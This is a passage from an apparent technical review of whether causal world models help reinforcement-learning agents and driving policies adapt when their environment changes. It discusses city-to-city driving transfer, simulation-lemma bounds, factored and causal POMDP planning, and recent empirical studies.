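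Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation directly in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*. They trained one policy to imitate drivers in Boston and another to imitate drivers in Singapore, then ran each policy in the other city. They also mirrored the maps, so that the Boston policy could drive on the right in a reflected Singapore. The table shows how often vehicles reached their goals.

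| Policy trained in | Same city | Other city | Other city, mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 55.8% | 42.3% | 44.0% |
| Singapore | 55.5% | 36.7% | 38.2% |

Mirroring corrected the driving side but closed only about a tenth of the gap to a locally trained policy. Wang and colleagues conclude that most of the difficulty comes from other differences, such as road geometry, junction layout, lane width and traffic density. Lanes in Singapore are often narrower, and the Boston policy tended to drift off the road there.

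The test may understate the importance of the driving side, because the same policy controlled every moving vehicle. Cars with Boston habits never met Singaporean drivers, though some still collided head-on after drifting to the right. Even so, the test raises a serious problem for the illustration, because changing sides may be a sparse change by itself, but a driver who moves to Singapore also meets many other changes.

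*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) gives similar evidence for SparseDrive, a system that drives from camera images and has no causal graph. After it was trained in Boston, its planned paths were off by an average of 0.61 metres there and 1.06 to 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore. Its collision rate was five times as high in one district as in another, although traffic drives on the left in all three. Adapting the system during the test recovered between 10% and 36% of the lost accuracy.

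*RoCA* (2025) reduced the loss before any adaptation. Its added training module more than halved one Boston-trained planner's collision rate in Singapore, to 0.211%.

### Practising on the new map

Wang and colleagues also adapted the Boston policy to Singapore without recordings of local drivers. They had copies of the policy practise together in a simulator built from Singapore's map, speed limits and typical traffic density. The reward depended only on reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and a penalty kept the policy close to its original driving style. Success rose from 42% to between 87% and 94%, depending on which stage of training they chose. A policy trained to imitate drivers in 3,200 Singapore recordings, about eight hours in total, reached only 55%.

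The method needs little real data, but it used a billion simulated steps of practice, which is about three years of driving at ten steps per second. Practising in Boston instead of Singapore helped much less with driving in Singapore. The method helped about as much between Boston and Pittsburgh, which both drive on the right, so its benefit isn't specific to a change in driving side.

Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, avoided the need to adapt by training policies entirely through simulated practice, without human examples. A policy trained only on maps of US cities scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, while one whose training included Singapore scored 0.748. Singapore was also among the best-scoring cities in a separate safety test, where the policy controlled one car among recorded traffic.

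The network is small and has no learned causal graph, but its inputs suit the task. It receives other road users and road segments as separate items, and the map's lane geometry shows which side to drive on. The reward favours alignment with the lane, so following the lane's direction works in both countries. The researchers also varied the vehicles' handling, the traffic signals and the permission to turn across oncoming traffic during training. They attribute the transfer to the varied handling and rewards.

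Wang and colleagues had a sharply different result, as their policy transferred poorly even after practice in Boston. One likely reason is that it began by imitating Boston drivers. Those drivers keep right, so a habit of keeping right fits the Boston data as well as a rule about lane directions. The contrast supports the argument's first premise, that a model needs suitable variables, and shows that designers can supply them without a learned graph.

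### A few new scenes, or a written rule

Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *To Route or to Adapt?*, fine-tuned a planner on 20 scenes from a Japanese suburb, mixed with 200 older scenes. Before fine-tuning, the planned paths in three new areas strayed sideways from the starting lane's axis by up to 12.4 metres on average. Fine-tuning reduced this to 6.9 metres, although two of the areas had supplied no training scenes. Even choosing the best of four existing specialist versions of the planner for every scene hardly helped.

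The move was within Japan, so traffic stayed on the same side of the road. A method can also easily score well on this measure without driving well. Two other adaptation methods scored well because their planned paths barely moved or ignored the scene. On nuPlan, fine-tuning in three cities reduced the sideways displacement in the fourth but made simulated driving worse.

A more literal way to change only the rules is to state them in words. In *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (2024), a planner fine-tuned on Singapore recordings first proposes a path in Boston. A language model then writes country-specific guidelines, and the planner uses them to produce a second path. This reduced planning errors without new driving data. Wang and colleagues object that written traffic codes don't capture how road geometry affects driving, which seems to account for much of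 the difficulty in Singapore.

Findings about what a planner responds to in one country may not hold in another. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests that edit pedestrians and other features of a scene and measure how the planned path changes. Only 60% of the results from Singapore fell within the ranges estimated in Boston. For every policy, making the scene look like night changed the path more than editing the pedestrian did, so a change in appearance could hide a correct response to a causal influence.

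### A developer's move from Britain to the United States

The British company Wayve has described the clearest case of a driving model switching from left-hand to right-hand traffic on real roads. Wayve first tested its British-trained model in the United States without any adaptation, according to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*. The model then trained on 500 hours of American data collected over eight weeks, and Autonomous Vehicle International reports that it adapted to US roads, signs, traffic laws and driving behaviour. Wayve says the model came to perform as well in the United States as it did in Britain.

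Wayve describes the system as a foundation model, a large general model trained on varied driving data, and doesn't attribute the result to a causal graph. Five hundred hours of data is little for adapting to a new country, but far more than the five trajectories in SPARTAN's adaptation tests. We also can't tell how much of that data the system needed to learn to drive on the other side of the road, because signs, road layouts and other drivers changed too.

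Later claims are about driving in new cities without new local data. In June 2025, Wayve (2025) said that one model had driven in 90 cities on three continents under human supervision, with no retraining or region-specific coding. Its test fleet had never driven in 62% of them before. By February 2026, the model had driven in more than 500 cities, according to an announcement on the website of Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor. But the training data came from more than 70 countries, so it could already cover a city's driving side and most of its traffic rules even if it included no driving from that city.

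## Does a more accurate causal model lead to better plans?

Variational Causal Dynamics and SPARTAN both predicted more accurately after a change than the models they were compared with, but no agent in either study used the predictions to plan. Better predictions improve a plan only if they lead the agent to choose a better action. Theory bounds how much a prediction error can worsen a plan, but only loosely. Experiments that measured both model quality and the agent's success have mostly found a weak connection, though several would have been very unlikely to find a strong one even if it existed.

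### How much a small error can cost

The simulation lemma compares a policy's value in the real environment with its value in a model. Value is the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount γ is below 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the value can't exceed 1 / (1 − γ) = 100.

The model's error, ε, is the total variation between its predictions and the true ones. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any event at the next step. If it is at most ε in every state, and the model has the rewards right, then

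value error ≤ γε / (1 − γ)²

For ε = 0.001, the limit is 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.0001 = 9.9, about a tenth of the whole scale. The limit is this large because about 100 future steps count at this discount, and a small error at each step can accumulate over all of them.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the original proof lets the error grow at every step, even after the model has misplaced more than 100% of the probability. (They use the L1 norm, which is twice the total variation, so the same error is 0.002 in their formulas.) Their corrected limit is

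value error ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − ε))

| Error per step (total variation) | Original limit on value error | Corrected limit | Most the agent can lose by planning with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.96 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 | 99.5 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 | 100 |

The last column is twice the corrected limit, capped at the maximum of 100. The limit is doubled because the model's estimate may be too high for a bad plan and too low for the best plan, each by the full value error, so an agent that chooses the bad plan can lose the sum of the two errors.

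Lobel and Parr use an environment with two states to prove that no smaller limit on the value error is possible. The agent starts in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the model includes a 0.1% chance per step of dropping into a state that gives no reward. The value calculated from the model is therefore 91 instead of 100. But the agent's actions make no difference in this environment, so the error doesn't reduce its reward. The lemma gives an upper limit on the harm from a bad model but doesn't predict the actual harm.

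An error matters when it changes which plan ranks first. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that if every candidate's estimated value is off by at most e, the agent still picks the best candidate whenever it leads the next best by more than 2e. For rollouts of H steps with outcomes scored between 0 and 1, e is at most H × ε plus any error in the scoring. With ten steps, ε = 0.001 and exact scoring, a lead of more than 0.02 is enough. A more accurate model can therefore leave the agent's choices unchanged.

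A sparse change can still make the limit useless, because ε covers the prediction of the whole state. For example, a felt pad might make the model badly wrong about one puck even though the other nine mechanisms are correct. Relearning that one mechanism makes the limit useful again, because the total variation for the whole state is at most the sum of the errors of its mechanisms.

The lemma is least informative for nearly deterministic physics. If the model predicts one exact position for a puck and is wrong by a millimetre, the total variation is 1, the same as for an error of a metre. Lobel and Parr mention related work on dynamics in which similar states lead to similar outcomes. In that setting, a small miss can count as a small error.

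### Less data to learn from, but still hard to solve

A Markov decision process describes a planning problem by its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. In a factored one, the transition function splits into one factor per variable, and each variable depends on only a few parent variables, as on the puck table. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of an administrator who looks after a ring of computers, earns money for each one that works and can reboot one per step. A working computer has a 95% chance of still working at the next step if the neighbour before it in the ring works, and a 47.5% chance if that neighbour has failed.

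Twenty computers have 2²⁰ (about a million) possible states. A full table of transition probabilities for the case where the administrator does nothing would contain about 1.1 trillion numbers, while the factored model needs only 80, four for each computer.

Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, show how knowing the graph reduces the experience a learner needs. A learner that must handle any decision process needs, in the worst case, on the order of one step for every combination of state and action, which is about 22 million here. If the learner knows the graph, the reward it loses depends on the number of parameters in the factors, which can be exponentially smaller than the number of combinations. *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization* (2024) similarly finds that, if the factorisation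 is exact, the data needed is almost proportional to the size of the largest component instead of the whole state space.

Osband and Van Roy assume for both of their algorithms that the learner already has a method for planning in the factored model. They warn that finding the best policy may take exponentially long even when the model is compact.

The difficulty is the value function, which assigns a value to every state. In the ring, a failed computer endangers its neighbour, which endangers the next one, so within 20 steps any computer can affect any other. The administrator's choices connect the computers even sooner, because the administrator can reboot only one at a time. How much computer 3's failure matters depends on whether computer 12 has also failed. The value can therefore depend on all 20 computers at once, although each mechanism has only two parents besides the action. According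 to *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (2013), structure in the model rarely produces structure in the value function.

Guestrin and colleagues approximate the value function by a sum of terms that each depend on only a few variables, for example one term per computer in a network. This let them handle problems with more than 10⁴⁰ states. If their policy iteration method converges, the agent loses at most 2γβ / (1 − γ) in value compared with the optimal policy, where γ is the discount factor and β measures how badly the approximation fits over one step. When γ is 0.99, this bound is 198 times β, and nobody can guarantee in advance that β will be small.

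*Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that even approximating the best value of a factored process is EXP-hard, so no algorithm can always do it in polynomial time. The proof uses artificial problems with astronomically large rewards, so practical problems may be much easier. Planners that sample action sequences, such as the cross-entropy method, don't need a value function, but they still have to find a good sequence among a huge number, and a sparser graph doesn't reduce that number.

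Knowing the factorisation can improve the plan as well as save data, because the agent can rule out impossible environments and plan less cautiously. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) studies agents that plan for the worst environment consistent with their data. In one example, a first variable is "on" with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and an independent second variable with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. A planner that only bounds the four joint probabilities has to guard against the distribution (0.18, 0.14, 0.24, 0.44), where the entries are for both on, only the first on, only the second on, and neither on. That distribution is impossible because a first entry of 0.18 requires probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, which would make the second entry 0.42.

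The shape of the set of possible environments makes exact planning hard, so Schnitzer and colleagues use an approximation that never overstates the guaranteed value. They report that factored learning needed orders of magnitude less data and produced better policies. However, these agents started with the correct factorisation and learned in an environment that didn't change.

### Planning when the change is unknown

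When its environment changes in an unknown way, an agent has to find out what is different while it pursues its goal. Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* describes how a planner could use a causal model to do both. Their example is a delivery rover that moves from a mild climate to a place with different friction, visibility and mechanical stress.

A POMDP is a decision process in which the agent doesn't observe the full state and so keeps a belief, which is a probability for every possible state. In the causal version, the agent keeps a probability for every pair of a state s and a shift σ. The shift specifies which mechanisms have changed and how. After each action and observation, the agent calculates

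new belief(s′, σ) ∝ P(observation | s′) × Σₛ belief(s, σ) × ∏ᵢ P(sᵢ′ | parents of sᵢ′; σ)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The product at the end is the factorised transition function with the mechanisms that σ changes. Shifts that predicted the observation well become more probable.

Suppose the blue puck has a felt pad under it with probability 0.5. The agent needs a hard push if there is a pad and a soft one if there isn't, and the wrong push always misses. Choosing at once gives a 50% chance of success. But the agent could first nudge the puck gently. The puck then stops almost immediately with probability 0.9 if it has a pad and 0.2 if it doesn't. If it stops, the probability of a pad rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) = 0.82. If it keeps sliding, the probability falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40) = 0.11. The agent then chooses the right push 85% of the time. A planner that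 works with beliefs will therefore nudge first, unless the penalty for nudging outweighs the gain of 35 percentage points in the chance of success.

If b is the probability of a pad, the hard push succeeds with probability b and the soft push with probability 1 − b. The value of the better push is the larger of these two probabilities, which forms a V when plotted against b. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that for any fixed number of steps, the best achievable value is always a maximum of linear functions like this, even when the shift is unknown. Standard POMDP algorithms rely on this property, so they still work.

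The calculation would be much easier if only a few things changed at once. If each of ten pucks may or may not have a pad, there are 1,024 possible shifts, but if at most one has a pad, there are only 11. The proof doesn't need this assumption, but a practical planner probably would.

The agent must start with a correct causal model and a set of possible shifts that includes the real one. A shift here replaces each value of a variable with others at fixed probabilities, regardless of the values of the variable's direct causes. It can't create a new influence, such as the force between two pucks with magnets glued to them. The paper is theoretical, so it's unknown how well such a planner would do in practice.

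### A graph that couldn't affect the actions

*CausalNav* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) tested whether agents with more accurate causal graphs perform better. The agents were trained on CartPole and on Pendulum, where the agent must swing up a rod and balance it. They were then tested with a CartPole pole 1.5 times as long and as heavy, and a Pendulum rod 1.25 times as long and 1.5 times as heavy. Each agent had a learned policy and a planner, which used a learned graph over the true state variables to advise the policy.

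On CartPole, 53% of the arrows in the learned graphs were correct, and the graphs contained 70% of the true arrows. The average F1 score, which combines these two measures and is 1 for a perfect graph, was 0.59, well above chance. But across ten training runs, the F1 score had little correlation with how much the agent outperformed its base controller (−0.15 on the original task and −0.18 after the change). On the original task, agents with larger prediction errors tended to gain more, with a correlation of 0.71.

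This is weak evidence against causal models, because the planner could never change what the agent did. A gate let the planner's advice through only when it matched the policy's preferred action, which the agent always took during testing anyway. Zhang and colleagues attribute any difference in CartPole scores to their system's averaging of three copies of the controller. In the run with the largest prediction error, a second gate blocked all of the planner's advice, and the agent still beat its base controller by 156 points. That gate used only prediction errors from the original environment, so it couldn't respond to the longer pole.

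The test had other problems. Training lasted only 4,096 steps, and final scores on the original CartPole task ranged from 169 to the maximum of 500. The longer, heavier pole lowered the average score only from 372 to 367, so there was almost no drop for a better model to prevent. With ten runs, a correlation of −0.15 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.5.

On Pendulum, the system switched the planner off in all ten runs. In earlier development runs, a stronger planner lowered the return by 34 to 54 points, or about 3% to 4%. But that planner considered only three simple patterns for each first action, such as repeating it eight times. Swinging the rod up takes well-timed pushes in both directions, so even a perfect graph might not have helped.

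### Consistent choices and good choices

*Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines how a planner scores action sequences. In the paper's version of MiniGrid, an agent crosses a small grid with walls to reach a goal cell while a blue ball moves around at random. The planner encodes each image as a list of numbers and prefers action sequences whose predicted list is close to that of the goal image. The ball affects these numbers, so its position can change the agent's choice even when it is irrelevant to reaching the goal.

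For each of 50 situations, the researchers fixed the agent's position, the goal and 300 candidate ten-step sequences, and changed only the ball. They then ran 50 complete episodes with each scoring method.

| What the planner compares with the goal | Same first action after the ball changes | Pairs of candidates that swap places | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image code | 40% | 19.1% | 10 of 50 |
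| Agent's part of the code | 90% | 5.3% | 6 of 50 |
| Agent's part, trained with state labels as well | 72% | 5.5% | 5 of 50 |
| Agent's position, estimated from the image | 62% | 7.8% | 11 of 50 |

Removing the ball from the score made the agent's choices far more consistent, but the agent didn't reach the goal more often. A planner can consistently prefer an action that makes little progress. Successes fell from 10 to 6, but this could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that removing irrelevant context does harm.

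An episode with a different planner may show what went wrong. The goal was four cells away in a straight line, with two wall cells in between. The successful route went around the walls, and its first step increased the distance to the goal to √17, or about 4.1 cells. A planner that minimises distance to the goal tends to avoid such steps.

Shi and colleagues therefore trained the system to predict the positions of the agent, the goal and the walls, and to search the resulting map for the best-scoring path. With the same full image code, this planner reached the goal in 78.8% of episodes, compared with 13.6% for the cross-entropy method. It also had labelled training images and knew the rules of movement, so not all of the gain came from the better score. Adding separate codes for the scene, the agent and the ball raised success to 82.4%, but the 95% confidence interval for that gain runs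 from −0.6 to 7.8 percentage points. Replacing the ball codes with ones from other episodes left success at 82.4%.

The environment's mechanisms never changed in these tests, and no planner used a causal graph of the dynamics. The tests measured only the effect of removing irrelevant information from a planner's score.

### Prediction error in successful and failed plans

Maes and colleagues compared prediction errors with planning results on Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. They ran 256 trials in each of four settings, ranging from training recordings to randomly generated situations with altered colours, shapes and sizes. Prediction errors were larger in the less familiar settings. Within each setting, though, successful and failed trials had largely the same range of errors for both world models they examined.

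One possible reason is that the researchers averaged the error over a whole trial. An error of a few millimetres hardly matters while the agent moves through empty space, but it can change which way the block turns on contact. Maes and colleagues instead suggest that unfamiliar inputs cause most of the failures, not the size of the error. In a separate test, one model's success rate fell from 50.8% to 6% when only the background colour changed.

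Average error can also mislead because planners tend to exploit a model's mistakes. A model can be accurate on recorded actions but wrong about other actions the planner compares. When trained only on recordings, a model called TD-MPC2 succeeded in just 12% of Push-T trials. Maes and colleagues suspect that its planner chose actions unlike any in the recordings, for which the predictions were wrong.

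None of these models learned a causal graph, so the study doesn't compare causal models with dense ones. It tests whether prediction accuracy correlates with planning success. Any argument that better predictions lead to better plans depends on that correlation.

### Changed backgrounds, objects and mazes

In *CausalDreamer*, Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026) did find higher returns. They took a large pretrained world model and sorted its image code into four groups by whether the information depends on the agent's actions and whether it matters for reward. They then trained the model further to predict the new code, and planned with the cross-entropy method. In the scores below, 0 is the performance of random actions and 1 is that of an expert.

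| Test | Pretrained model | CausalDreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Ten familiar tasks, average | 0.175 | 0.199 |
| Catching a ball in a cup, new background | 0.088 | 0.175 |
| Turning an object with a finger, new background | 0.087 | 0.316 |
| Pushing a banana instead of a cube | 0.005 | 0.222 |
| Three mazes with new layouts | 0.260, 0.388, 0.647 | 0.240, 0.363, 0.527 |
| All six altered tasks, average | 0.246 | 0.307 |
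| Four new environments, average | 0.028 | −0.055 |

CausalDreamer's whole gain on altered tasks came from the two new backgrounds and the new object. It did worse in all three mazes, and neither model did meaningfully better than random actions in the new environments.

Extra training alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement. The original model, given the same amount of extra training, scored 0.167 on the familiar tasks, slightly below its starting score. But Jha and colleagues don't report that comparison for the altered tasks, and they ran only 20 episodes per task, without significance tests.

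The new code separated out the background. When the researchers changed only the background, 74% to 79% of the change in the code fell in the groups meant for information that doesn't matter for reward, compared with 44% to 46% in the corresponding parts of the original code. But the planner's reward predictor still uses all four groups, so it is unclear why the separation helped.

CausalDreamer has no sparse causal graph either. Its transition network is as dense as before, and every group can depend on the action. The background tests changed the scene's appearance but not its mechanisms. The results are therefore evidence that sorting information by relevance can improve zero-shot robustness to a new appearance. They provide little evidence about whether a model with separate mechanisms plans better after one of those mechanisms changes.

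### Clearer gains in return

Jha and colleagues also describe a larger gain from another model, Causal-JEPA, which represents a scene as separate objects. Training hides an object's whole trajectory, so the model has to infer its motion from the other objects. On Push-T, Causal-JEPA reached 88.67% planning success, compared with 60.67% for a similar object-based model trained without this hiding. Since both models represented separate objects, the difference suggests that learning how objects affect one another can improve plans. The comparison didn't involve a changed environment.

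AdaRL's CartPole scores are more relevant to changed mechanisms. They were 14% to 23% higher with the causal graph than with the change factor alone. But the agent used the graph to choose which state variables its policy received and didn't search through rollouts, so its advantage may have come from ignoring irrelevant inputs rather than from predicting the cart's motion more accurately.

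## Can models without built-in causal structure adapt as well?

The strongest alternative to the causal account is that varied training data and fast learning let a model adapt as well without built-in causal structure. A dense model trained on hundreds of floors may handle a new floor like the ones it trained on. If it doesn't, some extra training may fix the error without anyone identifying which mechanism changed. Some of the driving results fit this view. The *TerraZero* policy had no learned graph, yet it drove about as realistically in Singapore whether or not its training maps included Singapore.

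### Practising on many kinds of floor

Domain randomisation means randomly varying the physics throughout training, usually in a simulator. On the puck table, each practice game would have its own friction and puck weights, and the designer hopes that the real table's values fall within the training range.

Whether this works for friction depends on how much of the past the model can use. Suppose a puck loses 1% of its speed per step on half of the training tables and 5% on the other half. A puck that moves 1 centimetre in its first step slides 100 centimetres on a slick table and 20 on a rough one. A model that receives only the current state can't distinguish the tables. Its best single prediction is a loss of 3% per step, so the puck slides about 33 centimetres in its rollouts, which is wrong for every table it trained on. Predicting a probability distribution instead hardly helps, because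 the model in effect draws a new friction value at every step of the rollout, and the draws average out.

Randomisation without memory therefore suits tasks where one way of acting works across the whole range, such as nudging the puck and looking again.

### Estimating friction from recent motion

A short memory solves the problem in this example. After ten steps, the puck has kept 90% of its speed on the slick table and 60% on the rough one. If each speed measurement is off by about 1%, the ratio of two measurements is off by about 1.4%, so ten steps are more than enough to tell the tables apart. A network trained on both tables can learn to compare the puck's current speed with its speed ten steps earlier. When the friction changes, the network can then update its estimate of the friction without any change to its weights.

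The best-known method of this kind is Rapid Motor Adaptation, developed for legged robots in 2021. The policy trains in simulation under randomised conditions and receives a short code computed from the simulator's true values, such as friction and payload. A second network then learns to estimate that code from the robot's recent states and actions, the only information available to a real robot. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, notes that the policy is model-free, so the robot adapts to loads, wear and terrain without an explicit world model.

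World models can also use codes of this kind. AdaRL's change factor and SPARTAN's intervention token are two examples, and most of AdaRL's improvement on CartPole came from the change factor rather than the graph.

As with the friction of the waxed table, such a code can represent only what varied in training.

### Retraining after a jump in error

An agent can also keep learning after its environment changes. Yang studied how it should do this, using DreamerV3, a dense world model whose policy trains on rollouts. Yang trained a simulated two-legged walker for 150,000 frames, then either doubled gravity or halved the strength of the motors.

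The obstacle is the replay buffer, the store of past experience used for training. It held about 150,000 transitions from before the physics changed. If the agent discards nothing, these still make up most of the buffer 90,000 frames after the change, and the model has to fit two contradictory sets of data.

Yang's agent watches its own error in predicting the dynamics. Each reading becomes a score z, the number of standard deviations by which the error exceeds its recent average. A running total then follows the rule

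S ← max(0, S + z − 0.5)

and the agent raises an alarm when S passes 8. An error that jumps to 3 standard deviations above normal adds 2.5 per reading, so the alarm comes at the fourth reading. The comparison uses a recent average because the error also drifts while the agent is still learning. Readings came every 100 frames, and in three runs with doubled gravity the alarm sounded 200 to 1,000 frames after the change, with no false alarm before it.

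After the alarm, the agent keeps its networks but cuts the buffer to the latest 10,000 transitions. Yang compared this with ordinary continued training and with restarting the dynamics part of the model from scratch. The table gives the average return (total reward per episode).

| Change | Frames after the change | Continued training | Restarted dynamics | Old data discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
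| Doubled gravity | First 30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Doubled gravity | Next 60,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Halved motor strength | First 30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Halved motor strength | Next 60,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |

In these runs, three per condition, Yang triggered the response at the exact moment of the change. Over the first 30,000 frames, discarding old data produced scores 95 to 153 points higher than restarting the model and 55 to 106 points higher than continued training. The restarted model later caught up. When the detector triggered the response to doubled gravity, discarding old data still beat continued training by about 203 points in the later period.

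The walker regained only about half of its earlier score of about 900, though a walker that weighs twice as much may not be able to score that high. All the runs started from the same trained agent, so the three seeds provide little evidence of how other agents would perform.

Discarding old data can also hurt performance. When Yang raised gravity by only 50%, much of the old experience was still useful. Continued training brought the return back to about 900, while the agent that discarded its old data levelled off at about 716.

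A causal model could in principle be more selective about which old recordings to discard. If someone sticks a felt pad under one of ten pucks, it could discard the old recordings of that puck and keep those of the other nine. This selectivity would help less if gravity doubled, because that changes the rules for many velocities at once. A model with a code for the current physics could keep every recording, because the code would identify which physics produced it. Yang tested neither alternative.

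### Better graphs or more random actions?

In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh (2026) tested whether world models with more accurate graphs also predict better. In three simulated tasks, agents had to open two doors in the right order, reach goals without colliding, or pass each other in a corridor with a single passing bay. Ghosh used recordings of expert agents whose actions were replaced with random ones at rates from 1% to 99%. A causal discovery algorithm estimated a graph from each set of recordings. Most of the models used a mask to weaken every input for which the algorithm had found little evidence of influence. One type of model received no graph.

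Ghosh trained 1,240 models and tested them on agents that behaved adversarially. Models with more accurate graphs tended to make smaller prediction errors, with a rank correlation of about 0.6 between graph error and prediction error. But the same correlation was 0.69 for the graph-free model, which never received those graphs.

The rate of random actions could explain the correlation, because more randomness improved both the graphs and the predictions. When Ghosh held the rate fixed, the correlation fell to −0.01. An expert in the corridor pulls into the bay exactly when the other agent approaches, so a model can't separate the effect of the expert's action from the effect of the approach. Random actions break that link, as random pushes would have done for the person who pushed harder on a damp table. In comparisons on equal data, the graph did not significantly help three types of masked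 model and made a fourth worse.

Some of the reported numbers are hard to reconcile. The rate of random actions had a correlation of −0.75 with graph error and −0.48 with prediction error. By the standard formula, the two errors should then still have a correlation of about 0.4 when the rate is held fixed, so Ghosh probably grouped the runs differently for different figures. In one appendix, the masked model also had only about a tenth of the graph-free model's error in two of the tasks when nearly all actions were random. The result for the graph-free model is more convincing than the exact −0.01, because that model has no graph that could have caused it.

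A bigger problem is that the mask can't represent most sparse graphs. It gives each input a single weight that applies to everything the network predicts. Suppose ten pucks never touch. Each puck's motion depends only on its own state, so the graph is as sparse as it can be, but every input still matters for one of the pucks. The mask would stay fully open, and the "causal" model would be the same as the dense one. Ghosh acknowledges this limitation for the two-door task. The mask left about 73% of the inputs open in that task, 94% in the corridor and 98% in navigation, so the study mostly compares dense models with nearly dense ones.

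The measure of graph error is also crude. It compares the eigenvalues of the two graphs' matrices, but different graphs can have the same eigenvalues. For example, if two pucks each influence only their own next state, both eigenvalues are 1, and they stay at 1 after adding a single arrow from red to blue or from blue to red.

Another of Ghosh's experiments is a fairer test of the graph. It replaced the estimated graph with the true one in the navigation task, where the true graph closes more than half of the inputs. This cut the error by 25% when the agents observed everything and by 10% when they didn't. But when Ghosh corrupted the masks, making the graph badly wrong, the error rose above that of the dense model, which has no graph, in all six combinations of task and observation mode.

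### Altered rooms and a misleading door

Ghosh then froze the models and tested them on seven altered layouts. Ghosh concludes that the graph helps with partial observation and with extrapolation to new layouts, but reports in an appendix that it gives no advantage under layout shift. Both can be true if the appendix describes the overall pattern and the conclusion describes exceptions to it. Overall, the masked and graph-free models did about equally well at every rate of random actions.

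The main exception is a stretched version of the two-door room. When the agents observed only part of the state, the masked model's error was 0.53 times the graph-free model's, and it did better in 87% of the compared cells. But the 0.53 ratio comes from the part of the room that the training data covered, so it isn't evidence of extrapolation into new space. A broader average of the ratio for the same layout is 0.88, and with full observation the mask made predictions worse. The finding needs to be replicated, since there were many ways to divide up the results.

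In another layout, Ghosh swapped the states of the doors, so that the blue door was open while the red one was shut, which can't happen in the normal task. No model predicted the doors correctly. The strange door signal also spoiled the graph-free model's predictions of where the agents would go, but the masked model still predicted the agents accurately, with less than 1% of the graph-free model's error. Leaving out irrelevant inputs should provide this kind of zero-shot robustness, and the result agrees with SPARTAN's results when irrelevant objects disappeared.

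In the only layout that clearly changed a rule of motion, an agent that walked into a wall reappeared at the opposite side of the room. Every model's average error stayed close to its original level, and Ghosh takes this as a sign that the failures in other layouts come from unfamiliar positions rather than fragile dynamics. But a frozen model can't learn the new rule, so it must be wrong whenever the rule applies, which hardly ever happened in the test. If an agent beside a wall faces each of the four directions equally often and picks evenly among seven actions, it walks into that wall on only one step in 28. The average error is therefore weak evidence of how well the models handled a changed mechanism.

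Random actions no longer gave models an advantage after Ghosh rearranged the room. Compared with each model's error in the original room, the median error was 1.9 times as high with 1% random actions and 5.3 times as high with 99%. The higher ratio partly reflects a lower starting error, since random actions had made the models much more accurate in the original room. Still, random movement in one room gives a model little information about coordinates that exist only in another.

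Ghosh retrained none of the models for the new layouts, so the study doesn't test few-shot adaptation, where separate mechanisms should help most. It also doesn't test planning.

### Predicting from causes alone

Leaving out inputs makes predictions less accurate when the data don't include every cause. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, measured this loss of accuracy on 16 tabular prediction tasks, such as diagnosing diabetes or predicting income. For each task, they chose the features that almost certainly influence the outcome, trained models on those alone, and tested them on data from a different group or setting.

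Models that used every available feature were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, within the error bars, on both familiar and new domains. Their accuracy generally fell no more in new domains than that of models using only causal features. Some features were effects of the outcome, such as high blood pressure in people with diabetes. Adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks that had them.

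The causal sets were often tiny, with only 5 of 7,491 features for hospital mortality. In seven tasks, the causal models often did little more than predict the most common answer. Nastl and Hardt say their findings don't contradict causal theory. Under the theory, a causal model has the best worst-case performance if it receives all the causes and the other variables can change by any amount, and they doubt that typical tabular data meet those conditions.

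Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, show how a missing cause produces this pattern. In their example,

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise

X = C₁ − C₂ + noise

where the causes and both noise terms have variance 1, and nobody observes C₁. Predicting Y from its observed cause C₂ alone gives an average squared error of 2. Adding X, which isn't a cause of Y, reduces the error to 1.5, because X carries information about C₁. X plays the part of the cloth that someone leaves beside the puck table on damp days.

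If X gains extra noise of variance v after training, the error of the model that uses X rises to 1.5 + v/4. That model remains the better one until v reaches 2, when the noise in X has three times its original variance. This agrees with Nastl and Hardt's experiments on artificial data, where causal features did best only after a strong shift. Zuo and Wang's method uses unlabelled inputs from a new environment to assess whether X is still reliable. It helped in their simulations, but only a little on census income data.

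Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply directly to Nastl and Hardt in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. In three of the datasets where causal models trailed furthest, they found that many features labelled causal had the least stable relationships with the outcome, while the relationships of many other features barely changed. Either the labels were wrong or hidden causes affected these relationships.

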